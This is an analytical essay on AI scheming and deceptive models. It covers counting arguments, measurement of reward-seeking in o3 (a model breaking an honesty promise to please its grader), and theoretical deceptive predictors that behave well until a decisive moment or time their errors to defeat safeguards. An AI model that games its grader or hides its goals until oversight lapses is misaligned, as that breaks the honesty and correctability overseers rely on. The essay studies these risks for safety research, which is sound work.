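In CoinRun, agents became much better at going for the coin when Langosco and colleagues put it in a random place in about 2% of the training levels. So few levels can have a large effect because the other 98% reward coin-seeking and running right equally. Suppose there are 100,000 training levels, and each of the 2,000 altered ones raises the weight of coin-seeking relative to running right by 1%. Together they multiply that relative weight by more than 400 million.

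The altered levels still don't single out the intended goal. The goal "get the coin on levels from the training set, and run right on all others" also fits them perfectly, as do astronomically many stranger goals. The agents didn't learn those, presumably because the network's simplicity bias disfavors them. So the number of unintended goals that fit the training data was a poor guide to what the agents would learn.

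### Carlsmith's counting argument

A well-known argument about advanced AI nevertheless starts from such a number. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works on AI risk, set it out in the 2023 report *Scheming AIs*. The report defines a schemer as a model that behaves well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. Its goal might be to build as many telescopes as possible, for example, and it might expect engineers to modify it if it performed badly. A model whose goal was to compute digits of pi forever would have the same reason to behave well, as would models with countless other long-term goals.

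Carlsmith gives two versions of the argument. The strict version is that a model that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal. So there are "more" high-reward schemers than high-reward non-schemers, and other things equal, we should expect training to select a schemer. The weaker, hazy version is that there seem to be "lots of ways" to become a schemer and still earn high reward, so without a specific reason why training would avoid them all, the possibility that it produces a schemer deserves substantial weight.

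Carlsmith finds the hazy version more compelling, though he admits that it is "not especially principled". He put the overall probability of scheming at about 25% for models that are capable of it and trained with ordinary methods. The strict version would make scheming nearly certain if nothing else mattered.

### The same argument predicts overfitting

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) replies with a parody. A network that generalizes has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that overfits, meaning that it fits the training data but fails on new cases, can do almost anything on inputs it hasn't seen. There are therefore "more" networks that overfit, so by this argument training should produce a network that overfits, but networks regularly generalize.

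Their numerical example is a network that learned to add two numbers of up to four digits from 992 solved problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers to each. About $10^{430{,}096{,}561}$ functions agree with the 992 training examples. By the counting proof of the no-free-lunch theorem, these functions get an average of one in 19,999 unseen problems right. Roughly one in $10^{185{,}000{,}000}$ of them gets more than half of the unseen problems right. If training picked one of these functions uniformly at random, nobody would ever see a network learn to add.

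Belrose and Pope use an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues to show that networks generalize even though they can represent functions that fit the training data and fail on new cases. Goldstein's team trained classifiers to fit the training data while also rewarding them for errors on other data. The resulting networks were nearly perfect on the training set but scored below 53% on new cases, where guessing gives 50%. Ordinary training reached 98.5%, and gradient descent often passed close to these bad networks in parameter space without ending at one.

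The parody works because both arguments use the same unstated step. Among models that do well in training, the odds of getting a schemer are

$$\frac{P(\text{schemer})}{P(\text{non-schemer})} = \frac{N_S}{N_N} \times \frac{\bar w_S}{\bar w_N},$$

where $N_S$ and $N_N$ are the numbers of models of each kind, and $\bar w_S$ and $\bar w_N$ are the average probabilities that training produces any particular one of them. Counting supplies only the first ratio. If there are a billion schemers for every non-schemer, but each is a billion times less likely, the odds are even. A counting argument that stops at the first ratio has assumed that the second is about 1, which amounts to a uniform prior over models. In the addition example, the second ratio was so small that it overwhelmed a first ratio of about $10^{185{,}000{,}000}$.

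The principle of indifference assigns equal probability to unknown possibilities, so its results depend on how one divides them up. If every goal counts as one possibility, schemers vastly outnumber non-schemers. If "schemer" and "non-schemer" count as one possibility each, the chance of a schemer is 50%. Belrose and Pope point out that dice fit the principle because people design them to land on each face equally often. A falling die can be at any angle, and a uniform prior over its final angles would wrongly predict that it often comes to rest on a corner.

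They think the hazy version of the counting argument fails too, because the same reasoning would predict overfitting, since there are also "lots of ways" to overfit. This parody is less convincing. Carlsmith's hazy argument applies only when there is no reason to expect otherwise, and there is an excellent reason not to expect overfitting, because researchers have tested countless networks on new data and found that they usually do well. Such tests provide much less reassurance about scheming, since a schemer would also try to do well on them. The success of deep learning therefore shows that training doesn't follow a uniform prior over functions, but it doesn't show how much weight training gives to schemers.

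### Counting algorithms instead of functions

Evan Hubinger, who led the 2019 work on internal optimizers, objected that he had never made the argument that the parody attacks. He thinks that counting functions is never sound, and that one should instead count algorithms, weighted by a prior that resembles deep learning as closely as possible. He usually thinks of these algorithms as programs written as infinite strings of bits.

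This way of counting gives the right answer for addition, so the parody's conclusion no longer follows. If a program that adds takes 200 bits, its share is $2^{-200}$, as under the universal prior. A program that stores the 992 answers in a table needs about 14,000 bits for the table alone, so all programs of that kind together have a share of around $2^{-14{,}000}$.

Unlike the table, a schemer doesn't have to store the right answers, because it works out what its trainers want and then does it. Whether schemers have a large share depends on how many bits their goals and extra reasoning take compared with the intended goal. Nobody knows the real numbers, but suppose describing the intended goal takes 1,000 bits and a simple long-term goal takes 50. Each schemer with such a goal then has an advantage of 950 bits, minus the bits its extra reasoning takes. But a capable model needs some representation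 of what its users want anyway. If pointing to that representation takes only 60 bits, the advantage shrinks to 10 bits, and the extra reasoning could easily cancel it.

Nora Belrose thought this version of the argument was even worse than the one that counts functions. No computer can run Solomonoff induction, and gradient descent works very differently, so she saw no reason conclusions about one should apply to the other. She also denied that there is a fact about which algorithm a network runs, apart from the network itself and the function it computes. If the claim is that more parameter settings produce schemers than honest models, she thought it was an empirical claim that could easily be false. Belrose challenged Hubinger to make the argument with the neural network Gaussian process, a mathematical description of very wide networks with random parameters.

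Hubinger agreed that this was exactly the kind of prior he had in mind. He added that it is very hard to connect such low-level descriptions to high-level properties like deception.

Belrose seems right that nobody has yet given a counting argument based on the actual bias of neural networks. Her doubt about algorithms is less persuasive, since researchers have found specific procedures inside trained networks, such as the one that merges records of reachable points in graph search. But finding a procedure in one network is much easier than estimating what share of all parameter settings would implement it. In his reply, Hubinger correctly identifies this share as the quantity to estimate, but he gives no evidence that it is large.

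### Does a network have a goal to count?

Belrose and Pope have another objection, which would apply even if some form of the indifference principle were true. The philosopher Michael Huemer has proposed restricting the principle to variables that explain the others. Under that rule, one could spread probability evenly over goals only if goals explain behavior, a view Belrose and Pope call goal realism. They prefer goal reductionism, the view that a network learns many heuristics for different contexts and that people talk about its goal to summarize the resulting behavior.

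Goal realism fits a network with a "goal slot", whose contents one could change without altering the rest of the system. Belrose and Pope doubt that training would produce one, and quote the researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that keeping a system ready for every possible goal takes a lot of resources. Millidge calls this a consequence of the no-free-lunch theorem. The theorem doesn't measure resource use, but the argument is plausible without it. Evidence from inside networks is mixed. The Sokoban network makes a new plan when someone moves a target, and the graph-search models accept any point as a destination. Both therefore have something like a goal slot, but each accepts only a narrow kind of goal.

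Even an explicit internal objective may poorly describe a system's behavior. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital system that uses a language model to generate many possible plans for an operation, uses a classifier to estimate each plan's risk of a malpractice lawsuit, and chooses the plan with the lowest estimate. With enough plans to choose from, the system will find ones that exploit quirks of the classifier, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating, rather than start blackmailing administrators to prevent lawsuits. This is a good reason not to assume that an internal objective leads to scheming, although the system still does something nobody wanted.

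The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection can't determine whether a frog snaps at flies or at small black dots, since the two nearly always coincide in the frog's environment. Belrose and Pope reply that the frog has no precise inner goal for selection to determine. Selection only has to produce systems that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet. That is enough as long as those situations resemble the ones in which selection took place. But an agent that has learned to run right will miss a coin in the middle of the level, whether or not it has a precise inner goal.

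CoinRun also shows that an agent can generalize well without having the right goal. The agents didn't overfit in the usual sense, because they could play levels they had never seen. Belrose and Pope argue that deep learning must be strongly biased toward the generalizations people want, or it would have no economic value. This is true of most tasks people currently pay for, but it provides less evidence about situations that training never covered, or where a model has learned that different rules apply. Without the uniform prior, the strict counting argument gives no reason to expect schemers, but its failure is no evidence that the goals a network learns are good.

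### Inferring goals from behavior

If counting can't determine a model's goals, observing its behavior isn't enough either. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that an agent's goals can't be inferred from complete knowledge of its behavior alone, and that preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem. They were mainly concerned with inferring human preferences, but the result applies to any agent.

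Let $\pi$ be the agent's policy, a full description of what it does in every situation. An explanation of the policy has two parts. The reward function $R$ describes what the agent wants, and the planner $p$ describes how it turns wants into actions, including any errors it makes. The explanation fits if $p(R) = \pi$. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that very different explanations always fit. For an agent that runs past a coin, they include these:

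| Planner | Reward function | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks the best action | 1 for doing what $\pi$ does, 0 for anything else | The agent wants to do exactly what it does |
| Always picks the worst action | $-1$ for doing what $\pi$ does, 0 for anything else | The agent hates everything it does |
| Follows $\pi$ whatever the reward | 0 for everything | The agent wants nothing |

Watching the agent in more situations can't help, because $\pi$ already includes them all. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't rule out the absurd ones either, because they are about as simple as an explanation can be. Describing any row of the table takes only a description of $\pi$ plus a few fixed instructions, so the length is at most $K(\pi) + c$, where $K(\pi)$ is the length of the shortest description of the policy and $c$ is a constant. No explanation can be much shorter than that, because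 one can calculate $\pi$ from any planner and reward that fit it.

A sensible explanation, such as "the agent wants the coin but has a habit of running right", would probably be longer, because separating wants from habits takes information that isn't needed to describe the behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that one must add assumptions about what counts as an error, which behavior alone can't supply. People make such assumptions about one another all the time, for instance that someone who loses a chess game was trying to win.

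Like the no-free-lunch theorems, this result rules out an inference only when no assumptions are made. It also concerns only an agent's behavior. Researchers with access to a neural network can change something inside it and see how its behavior changes, but they must then assume that they know what they changed.

### Measuring reward-seeking

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to test for one unintended goal. During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's outputs. A model could learn to do what its developers intend, or whatever it thinks the grader will reward. When the grader rewards the intended behavior, both goals lead to the same output, as with the coin and the end of the level. The researchers define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behavior depends on its beliefs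 about the grader.

They couldn't just state the grader's preferences in the prompt, because capable models may recognize this as a test and choose the answer they think the evaluators want. They changed the models' beliefs by training them on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and style guides. The method works as follows:

1. Train one copy of the model on documents which indicate that the grader prefers one behavior and that another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite.
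2. Train another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. Give both copies the same tasks and compare how often they show the behavior.

If $R(G_f, D_{\neg f})$ is the rate of behavior $f$ when the grader $G$ prefers it and the other authority $D$ prefers the opposite, the gap is

$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

A positive gap means the model's behavior favors the grader. Most comparisons use rates converted to log-odds, because a rate already near 0% or 100% has little room to move.

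The documents have to describe both authorities. In early experiments where they described only one, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership adopted a coding style after reading that European law favored it, reasoning that the leadership must want to follow the law. To check the final method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. On short programming tasks, each version consistently sided with the authority it had learned to please.

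They then applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement-learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest and could finish the job only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
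|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Believing that the grader rewarded finishing the task roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise early in training and multiplied them by almost 70 later. The late version had broken the promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so the documents about a grader that rewards honesty caused nearly all the change. Højmark and colleagues suspect that all the documents made honesty more salient to the model, which would lower both rates but can't easily explain why the gap between them grew.

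Coding choices with no moral content, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks, provide better evidence that the change concerned the grader. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average tendency to side with the grader rose during training. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and European law, the gap between them stayed flat or changed comparatively little. However, the trend with the grader varied between tasks, and the experiments covered only coding environments, where reinforcement learning puts models under especially strong pressure to pass tests.

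Training gpt-oss-120b to exploit flawed tests for reward had a larger effect, raising its average shift toward the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points. Although the model had learned a particular way of cheating, it also followed the grader's preference more on other tasks.

Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that these changes in behavior have more than one possible explanation. The documents may have changed what the models valued instead of what they believed about the grader. The three versions of gpt-oss-120b provide good evidence against this alternative, because the researchers knew what each version had learned to please and the method identified it. Using the method on a model whose goals nobody knows still requires assuming that it works equally well there.

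The measurements also don't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from a schemer that wants approval to avoid modification, because both would follow the grader while it is watching. So this is evidence that training can produce an unintended goal, but only weak evidence for the kind of goal in Carlsmith's argument.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always seem to produce the effect. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the experiment with Olmo 3 and didn't find it. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of training. This was a small project for a training course, and OpenAI probably trained o3 with much more reinforcement learning, so both results may be correct. Researchers will need more models with published training histories to find out which differences matter.

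### How traits spread during training

Reinforcement learning can make a trait more common even if nobody rewards it. Suppose a model gives four answers to a question with equal probability. Two are right and get a reward of 1, and two are wrong and get 0. Both right answers and one of the wrong ones sound confident, so the model sounds confident 75% of the time. If training multiplies each answer's probability by its reward and then rescales the probabilities, only the right answers remain, and the model sounds confident 100% of the time.

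The Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology, describes this change. If $r$ is an answer's reward, $s$ is 1 for an answer with the trait and 0 otherwise, and the answers themselves don't change, then the share of answers with the trait changes by

$$\Delta \bar s = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(r, s)}{\bar r}.$$

The covariance in the example is 0.125 and the average reward is 0.5, so the share rises by 0.25, from 75% to 100%. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a simple simulated policy that chose among 16 actions for each of 512 prompts. The reward depended only on an action's quality, but traits that tended to accompany high quality became more common, and those that tended to accompany poor quality became rarer. The paper also uses the equation to track traits in small language models.

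"Running right" spread through the CoinRun agents in this way. On the standard levels, it accompanied reward as reliably as going for the coin did. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* generalizes the idea to patterns of thought. A pattern spreads to the extent that the behavior it produces causes training to select that pattern, and an implicit prior also affects which patterns win. The model has the same structure as the equation for the odds of a schemer. When several patterns earn the same reward, the prior determines which of them wins.

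Teun van der Weij and colleagues took this further in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, splits the change in how common a trait is into the effects of separate training pressures and measures each one. They checked the framework on several reinforcement-learning setups and hope such measurements will help researchers compare and test the qualitative arguments that now dominate the subject.

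*Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied reinforcement learning environments make reward-seeking more likely to emerge. A simple calculation shows why this might happen. Suppose a model starts with a different trick for each environment, which it uses in 10% of its attempts there, and thinks about what the grader will reward in only 0.01% of attempts in every environment. Both strategies succeed whenever the model uses them, and each success makes the model use that strategy more often. With 100 environments and one attempt in each, the model uses each trick 0.1 times on average and thinks about the grader 0.01 times, so the tricks spread faster. With 10,000 environments, it still uses each trick 0.1 times on average but thinks about the grader once, so reward-seeking spreads faster. The two are equal at 1,000 environments.

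If reward-seeking were ten times rarer at the start, it would need ten times as many environments to make up for it. The boundary between the two outcomes is therefore a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. *Physics of RL* describes a more detailed toy model whose boundary is also roughly straight, so enough variety can compensate even for a very low starting probability. Both calculations assume that success in one environment makes a model more likely to use the same strategy in others. If models learn to think about graders only in coding tasks, adding chess and poetry environments won't help reward-seeking spread.

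This hypothesis is consistent with CoinRun, where more variety made the agents pursue the intended goal. Variety works against any strategy that fails in some of the environments, as running to the right did. Doing what the developers intend works across environments too, so variety could favor it over narrow tricks just as much as it favors reward-seeking. But a grader sometimes makes mistakes, and a model that anticipates them earns more reward than one that does what the developers intended.

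The remedy for CoinRun therefore has no exact equivalent for reward-seeking. Langosco and colleagues could move the coin so that an agent that simply ran right got no reward. But a reward-seeker that predicts its grader correctly scores well in every environment that grader scores. More varied environments can't penalize it unless they make predicting the grader difficult or too much effort. Developers can make the grader more accurate, which reduces the advantage of reward-seeking over doing what they intended, but even a perfect grader would only make the two equally successful. The bias of the training process would then determine which one the model learned.

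## What regret bounds guarantee against a deceptive predictor

A predictor in a candidate pool, or a program in a Bayesian mixture, could behave like a schemer if it were itself an optimizer. It would predict as accurately as it could until a wrong prediction served its goal. Schurz's deceivers soon damage their own records, but this predictor's record would show no sign of deception before that wrong prediction.

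### What happens to its weight

Suppose a Bayesian mixture contains two hypotheses about a series of yes-or-no events. The honest one is always right and starts with a weight of 1/1,000. The deceptive one starts with 999/1,000 and makes the same predictions for the first 10,000 events.

1. Before the error, both hypotheses give every event a probability of 1. Bayes' rule leaves their weights at 999 to 1, however long this continues.
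2. At event 10,001, the deceptive hypothesis is certain of the wrong outcome. The mixture gives the actual outcome a probability of only 1/1,000 and loses about 10 bits.
3. After the error, the deceptive hypothesis has a weight of zero and can never recover. The mixture predicts perfectly from then on.

These 10 bits are the most that the mixture bound allows, and they all fall on one event that the deceptive hypothesis chose.

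Exponential weights react less sharply because the loss in any round is at most 1. With ten methods and 10,000 rounds, the learning rate is about 0.043, so a completely wrong prediction reduces a method's weight by only about 4% relative to methods that were right. If a deceptive method's total loss is 100 lower than that of each of the other nine, it has 89% of the weight. It can then make almost 50 such errors before its share falls below half.

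### When the losses fall and what they cost

For ten methods and 10,000 rounds, the meta-inductive bound allows about 270 lost rounds. That may be fine for weather forecasts, but the bound doesn't restrict which rounds are lost. Suppose one of the 10,000 rounds involves an irreversible decision. If 270 errors fall at random, the chance that one of them hits this round is 2.7%, but an optimizer that chooses when to err needs only a single error to get that decision wrong.

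In *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021), AI alignment researcher Abram Demski points out that even a guaranteed low frequency of errors permits an error at a very important time. A prior can therefore be nearly ideal for prediction and still be unsafe to base decisions on.

Giving the crucial round a larger loss doesn't help. Losses can't exceed 1, so if one error is a million times as serious as each of the others, it has to count as 1 and each of the others as a millionth. The bound then allows a regret of 270 times the largest loss.

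Regret can also fail to reflect the disaster, because it compares the meta-inductivist with the best method in the pool. Suppose the deceptive method is right in 9,999 of 10,000 rounds and no other method is right in more than 9,000. A meta-inductivist that copied the deceptive method in every round, including the one catastrophic error, would have zero regret.

### Is the universal prior malign?

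This matters only if deceptive hypotheses have substantial weight. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2016 that the universal prior might give them that weight. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) restates Christiano's argument that many programs will contain agents with preferences, who will try to influence the prior's predictions and succeed. A universe with laws can have a very short description. In Xu's example, Conway's Game of Life, a few rules determine which cells on a grid live or die, but the results can be very complex.

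Christiano retold the argument as a story in the comments on Michael Cohen's *Response to "What does the universal prior actually look like?"*. It goes roughly as follows:

1. A civilization inside one of these simulated universes discovers that its physics is a remarkably short program. It suspects that someone elsewhere is using the program as a hypothesis.
2. It studies what kinds of beings would use a universal prior, what data they would see and which of their decisions would matter.
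3. It guesses which physical events might count as the program's output, such as those with the highest energy, and arranges them to reproduce the data.
4. When the predictions start to affect an important decision, it changes the output to suit its own goals.

The ordinary explanation of the data also takes many bits to specify, though it seems much simpler. To predict the pixels from a particular camera, an honest program must simulate physics and then find that camera. Suppose the physics takes 300 bits in either case and finding the camera takes 200. If the civilization's program needs 100 bits for its output rule and loses another 50 because the civilization divides its efforts among many targets, its total is 450 bits, compared with 500 for the honest program. That gives it about $10^{15}$ times the honest program's weight. These figures are made up, and others like them could support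 either conclusion, because nobody knows the real ones.

Cohen, who also works on AI safety, objected that the civilization can't observe how its program produces output. If the program has 80 output instructions with three options each, physics inside the simulation looks the same under all $3^{80}$ possibilities. Intelligence and effort can't improve on a guess here, and Cohen noted that the no-free-lunch theorems do apply. Christiano replied that the civilization could ignore the rules it can't affect and cater to many of the others at once. Very few output rules would pick out an old camera either.

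Cohen is right that there is a limit to how well the civilization can guess. But Christiano's comparison with the camera is the relevant one, and Cohen's argument doesn't show that the civilization would do worse than the camera.

*Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* raises another doubt. The argument works only if understanding the prior well enough to manipulate it takes much less computing power than using it. A commenter replied that such gaps are common, because the same problem nearly always has both slow and fast algorithms. This makes the gap plausible but doesn't show that it exists. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) reject Christiano's argument, along with five others, as a reason to expect human extinction from systems trained to imitate people.

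### Would penalizing running time help?

Simulating a civilization takes a huge amount of computation, and even a modest deceptive program has to spend time checking whether training is over. A strong penalty on running time might therefore remove deception. Christiano posed this as a question about minimal circuits, the circuits that solve a task with the fewest logic gates.

Hubinger argued in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019) that the penalty can fail:

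1. Take a family of tasks so varied that the smallest circuit for all of them has to learn. Each input might contain a set of labeled images and a new image to classify.
2. The circuit searches for a policy that suits the task, then runs it. The circuit as a whole is as small as possible, but the policy it finds need not be, because the fastest search doesn't always find the fastest policy.
3. Suppose that on one of the tasks, this search finds a deceptive policy.
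4. Combine all the tasks into one, with a random first step that determines which of them comes up. The smallest circuit for the combined task is the same circuit, so it sometimes behaves deceptively.

One commenter asked why the circuit wouldn't just contain a good policy for each task. Hubinger answered that storing policies takes more gates as the number of tasks grows, while a learning procedure doesn't need more. This is convincing when the family of tasks is very large. Another commenter observed that the proof never uses any property of deception, so it would work for any other behavior too. Step 3 therefore assumes the part that is hardest to establish. The argument gives reason to doubt that a time penalty guarantees against deception, but no reason to think that minimal circuits are usually deceptive.

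Demski considers combining the penalties on program length and running time, for example by counting each doubling of running time as one more bit of length. A deceptive program could still spread its extra computation, such as cracking a password, over years of operation, so that it adds little at each step. Demski also suggests that a short piece of added code might turn any honest program into a deceptive one. If that code took 30 bits, the length penalty would give the deceptive version about a billionth of the honest version's starting weight, but other deceptive programs might still outrank the honest one.

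### Asking for help when hypotheses disagree

If deceptive hypotheses can't be excluded, a learner can at least stop any one of them from controlling what it does. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed such a learner. It imitates a demonstrator, such as a human expert, and can hand any decision back to the demonstrator. At each step it does the following:

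1. It ranks its models of the demonstrator by posterior weight. A model belongs to the leading set if its weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of itself and all the models above it.
2. It gives each action $a$ the lowest probability that any leading model gives it.
3. These minimums add up to less than 1 if the models disagree. With the remaining probability,

$$\theta = 1 - \sum_a \min_{\pi} \pi(a),$$

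it asks the demonstrator to act, and updates its weights on the result.

Suppose the demonstrator is a nurse who leaves a patient's dose unchanged with probability 0.9 and raises it with probability 0.1. One leading model predicts these probabilities correctly, and a deceptive one predicts 0.2 and 0.8. The learner leaves the dose unchanged with probability 0.2, raises it with probability 0.1 and asks the nurse with probability 0.7. The nurse, when asked, raises the dose with probability 0.1, so the total probability of a higher dose is 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.17. This is more than the nurse's own 0.1, but the deceptive model can never more than double that probability. If the nurse would never raise the dose, the learner won't either.

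This protection requires the correct model to be in the leading set. Cohen and colleagues assume the learner's list contains an exact model of the demonstrator, with some starting weight $w$. They prove that the probability of this model ever leaving the leading set is at most $\alpha/w$, so $\alpha$ should be far below $w$. Their results about bad events also assume that an action has the same consequences whether the learner or the demonstrator chose it.

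The learner asks less and less often. If there are $|A|$ possible actions, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \theta_t^3\right] \le |A|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w} + 12\right).$$

The sum can stay finite over an infinite run only if the chance of asking tends to zero. But the bound is extremely loose. With two actions, $w = 1/1{,}000$ and $\alpha = 1/100{,}000$, it is about $5 \times 10^{19}$, which would allow the learner to ask at every step for longer than any real system will run.

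A simulation of a travel agency was much more encouraging. The learner had about half a million models of how an agent chooses restaurants for three fussy clients, who quit if the choices clearly don't match their tastes. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run, or about 4% of the times a client needed a restaurant. No client quit. However, none of the models was an optimizer waiting for the right moment to deceive.

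Cohen and colleagues also prove that if a bad event is unlikely enough under the demonstrator, it is unlikely under the learner. The guarantee improves very slowly, roughly with the cube of the logarithm of the demonstrator's probability. With the same settings and 1,000 steps, guaranteeing that the event's probability under the learner stays below 1% would require its probability under the demonstrator to be less than one in a number with hundreds of millions of digits. The theorem is therefore most useful for things the demonstrator would never do.

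### How many questions are necessary?

In the discussion of Cohen's post about this work, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), Christiano described a case where any safe learner has to ask many questions. There are $N$ equally likely hypotheses, one of them correct, and $N$ critical decisions. On one decision, all the bad hypotheses favor the same disastrous action. On each of the others, a single bad hypothesis counts against the correct action. The learner can't tell in advance which decision is which, so it has to ask every time. The number of questions therefore grows with $1/w$, whereas the loss in the mixture bound grows with $\log(1/w)$.

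Cohen thought this case unrealistic, because most wrong models of a person would fail within a few observations. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, proposed an algorithm that uses this. Suppose the demonstrator is predictable, every answer is yes or no, the correct hypothesis has a weight of at least $\delta$, and malign hypotheses have a total weight of at most $\varepsilon$. The learner discards every hypothesis with a weight below $\delta$. It answers yes if the hypotheses that predict yes outweigh the rest by more than $\varepsilon$, or if all the remaining hypotheses predict yes. It answers no by the same rule, and otherwise asks the demonstrator.

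At first, each question eliminates about half of the remaining weight. Once the remaining weight is close to $\varepsilon$, each question still eliminates at least one hypothesis, so the total is about

$$\log_2\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}.$$

With $\varepsilon$ at one in a million and $\delta$ at one in a billion, that is about 1,020 questions. The result depends almost entirely on how much weight malign hypotheses have relative to the correct one. Christiano pointed out that if models take a trillion bits to describe, an honest one could easily need 100 bits more than a deceptive one. The deceptive model would then have around $10^{30}$ times the weight of the honest one, and the algorithm would be useless.

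Cohen and Christiano also disagreed about whether one question would expose many deceptive hypotheses at once. Cohen expected that it would, because many of them would choose the same few important moments to deceive the learner. Christiano answered that a competent deceiver would avoid a moment when the learner was almost certain to ask. This seems right if good opportunities are plentiful, but less so if only a few decisions matter.

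### Who controls when the learner asks?

Demski's *Prospectus* lists several problems with requiring agreement. The one it calls the deal-breaker is that a deceptive hypothesis can force a question at any time by disagreeing, even though it can't dictate the answer. It could do so when the human is likely to answer badly, or when stopping to ask is dangerous, as when a self-driving car is swerving to avoid a crash. The theorems about bad events exclude this attack by assumption, because they require an action to have the same effect whoever chose it and ignore the delay caused by asking.

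One also cannot keep the learner somewhere safe until it no longer needs to ask because, as Demski notes, there is no computable limit on how long that could take for programs up to a given length. Demski also doubts that any hypothesis will model a person exactly. Even if a brain had only 100 neurons with ten possible settings each, there would be $10^{100}$ candidates.

Kosoy replied that agreement can still work if the prior is good enough, and that the resulting AI would be used only to help design a better AI, not to drive a car. That use avoids the most obvious emergencies, but a deceptive hypothesis could still wait until its human supervisor was tired or misinformed.

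### Pessimism about new events

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) limit when an agent can do something for the first time instead of limiting its total loss. Their agent chooses actions to maximize reward under a universal prior. Its actual rewards are between 0 and 1, but its prior allows for a large negative reward, $-L$. Whenever its expected future reward falls to $-1$ or below, it hands control to a trusted mentor. It also does so at random times, to learn from what the mentors do.

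The safety result relies on hypotheses that resemble deceptive ones. For every hypothesis in the prior, another makes the same predictions until some event $E$ first happens, then predicts a reward of $-L$ forever. Experience can't refute it while $E$ has never happened. Suppose these pessimistic hypotheses have 1/1,000 of the total weight and $L$ is 2,000. If the agent caused $E$, its expected reward would be at most

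$$0.999 \times 1 - 0.001 \times 2{,}000 = -1.001,$$

so it won't be the first to cause $E$. A deceptive hypothesis can't talk the agent into it by promising a great reward, since it can't promise more than 1 and has a pessimistic counterpart of its own.

In general, $L$ must be at least $2^{K(E)+C}$, where $K(E)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognizes the event and $C$ is a constant. If that program is 100 bits long, $L$ must be at least about $10^{30}$ even without the constant. The bound on how often the agent hands over control for safety grows in proportion to $L$, so protecting against complicated disasters could leave the mentors in charge almost permanently.

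The exploration schedule also requires mentors to act often for a very long time. If each future reward counts for 1% less than the one before, mentors still act about 70% of the time around step one million, and about 4% around step one trillion. In the long run, the agent does nearly as well as its best mentor, or better.

The guarantee covers only the first occurrence of an event, so it doesn't protect against harmful uses of familiar actions, such as sending a misleading email. It also assumes that the mentors never cause the event themselves. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that the agent can't be computed exactly, that it avoids good new things along with bad ones, and that it might build a successor without the same restrictions.

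### Networks trained by gradient descent

The timing problem carries over directly to neural networks, because training loss and test scores are averages.

The guarantees mostly don't carry over to neural networks. A network has one set of parameters instead of a weighted list of hypotheses, so an error doesn't shift weight from a deceptive hypothesis to an honest one. Further training might remove a deceptive goal, or it might only teach the network to avoid that error. If the parameters stay fixed after training, even an obvious error doesn't change the network until someone retrains it.

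Christiano's argument about simulated civilizations doesn't apply directly to neural networks either, because a network has far too little computation to simulate one. But Hubinger, commenting on Demski's *Prospectus*, warned that the bias of neural networks could favor deceptive models even if the universal prior didn't, and doubted that the two questions were closely related. Demski replied that if only the universal prior were safe, that would be a strong argument for approximating it more directly, though doing so would mean giving up a great deal.

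Asking for help is the easiest of these remedies to imitate. Engineers could train many networks from different random starting points and call a human when the networks disagree. Running 100 networks takes about 100 times as much computation as running one. The method also works only if at least one network is both accurate and honest. If each training run had an independent 10% chance of producing such a network, 44 runs would give a 99% chance of at least one. Demski thinks the runs are probably far from independent, since they share the same training method. If they all succeed or fail together, 44 runs are no better than one, and 44 deceptive networks with the same goal might never disagree.
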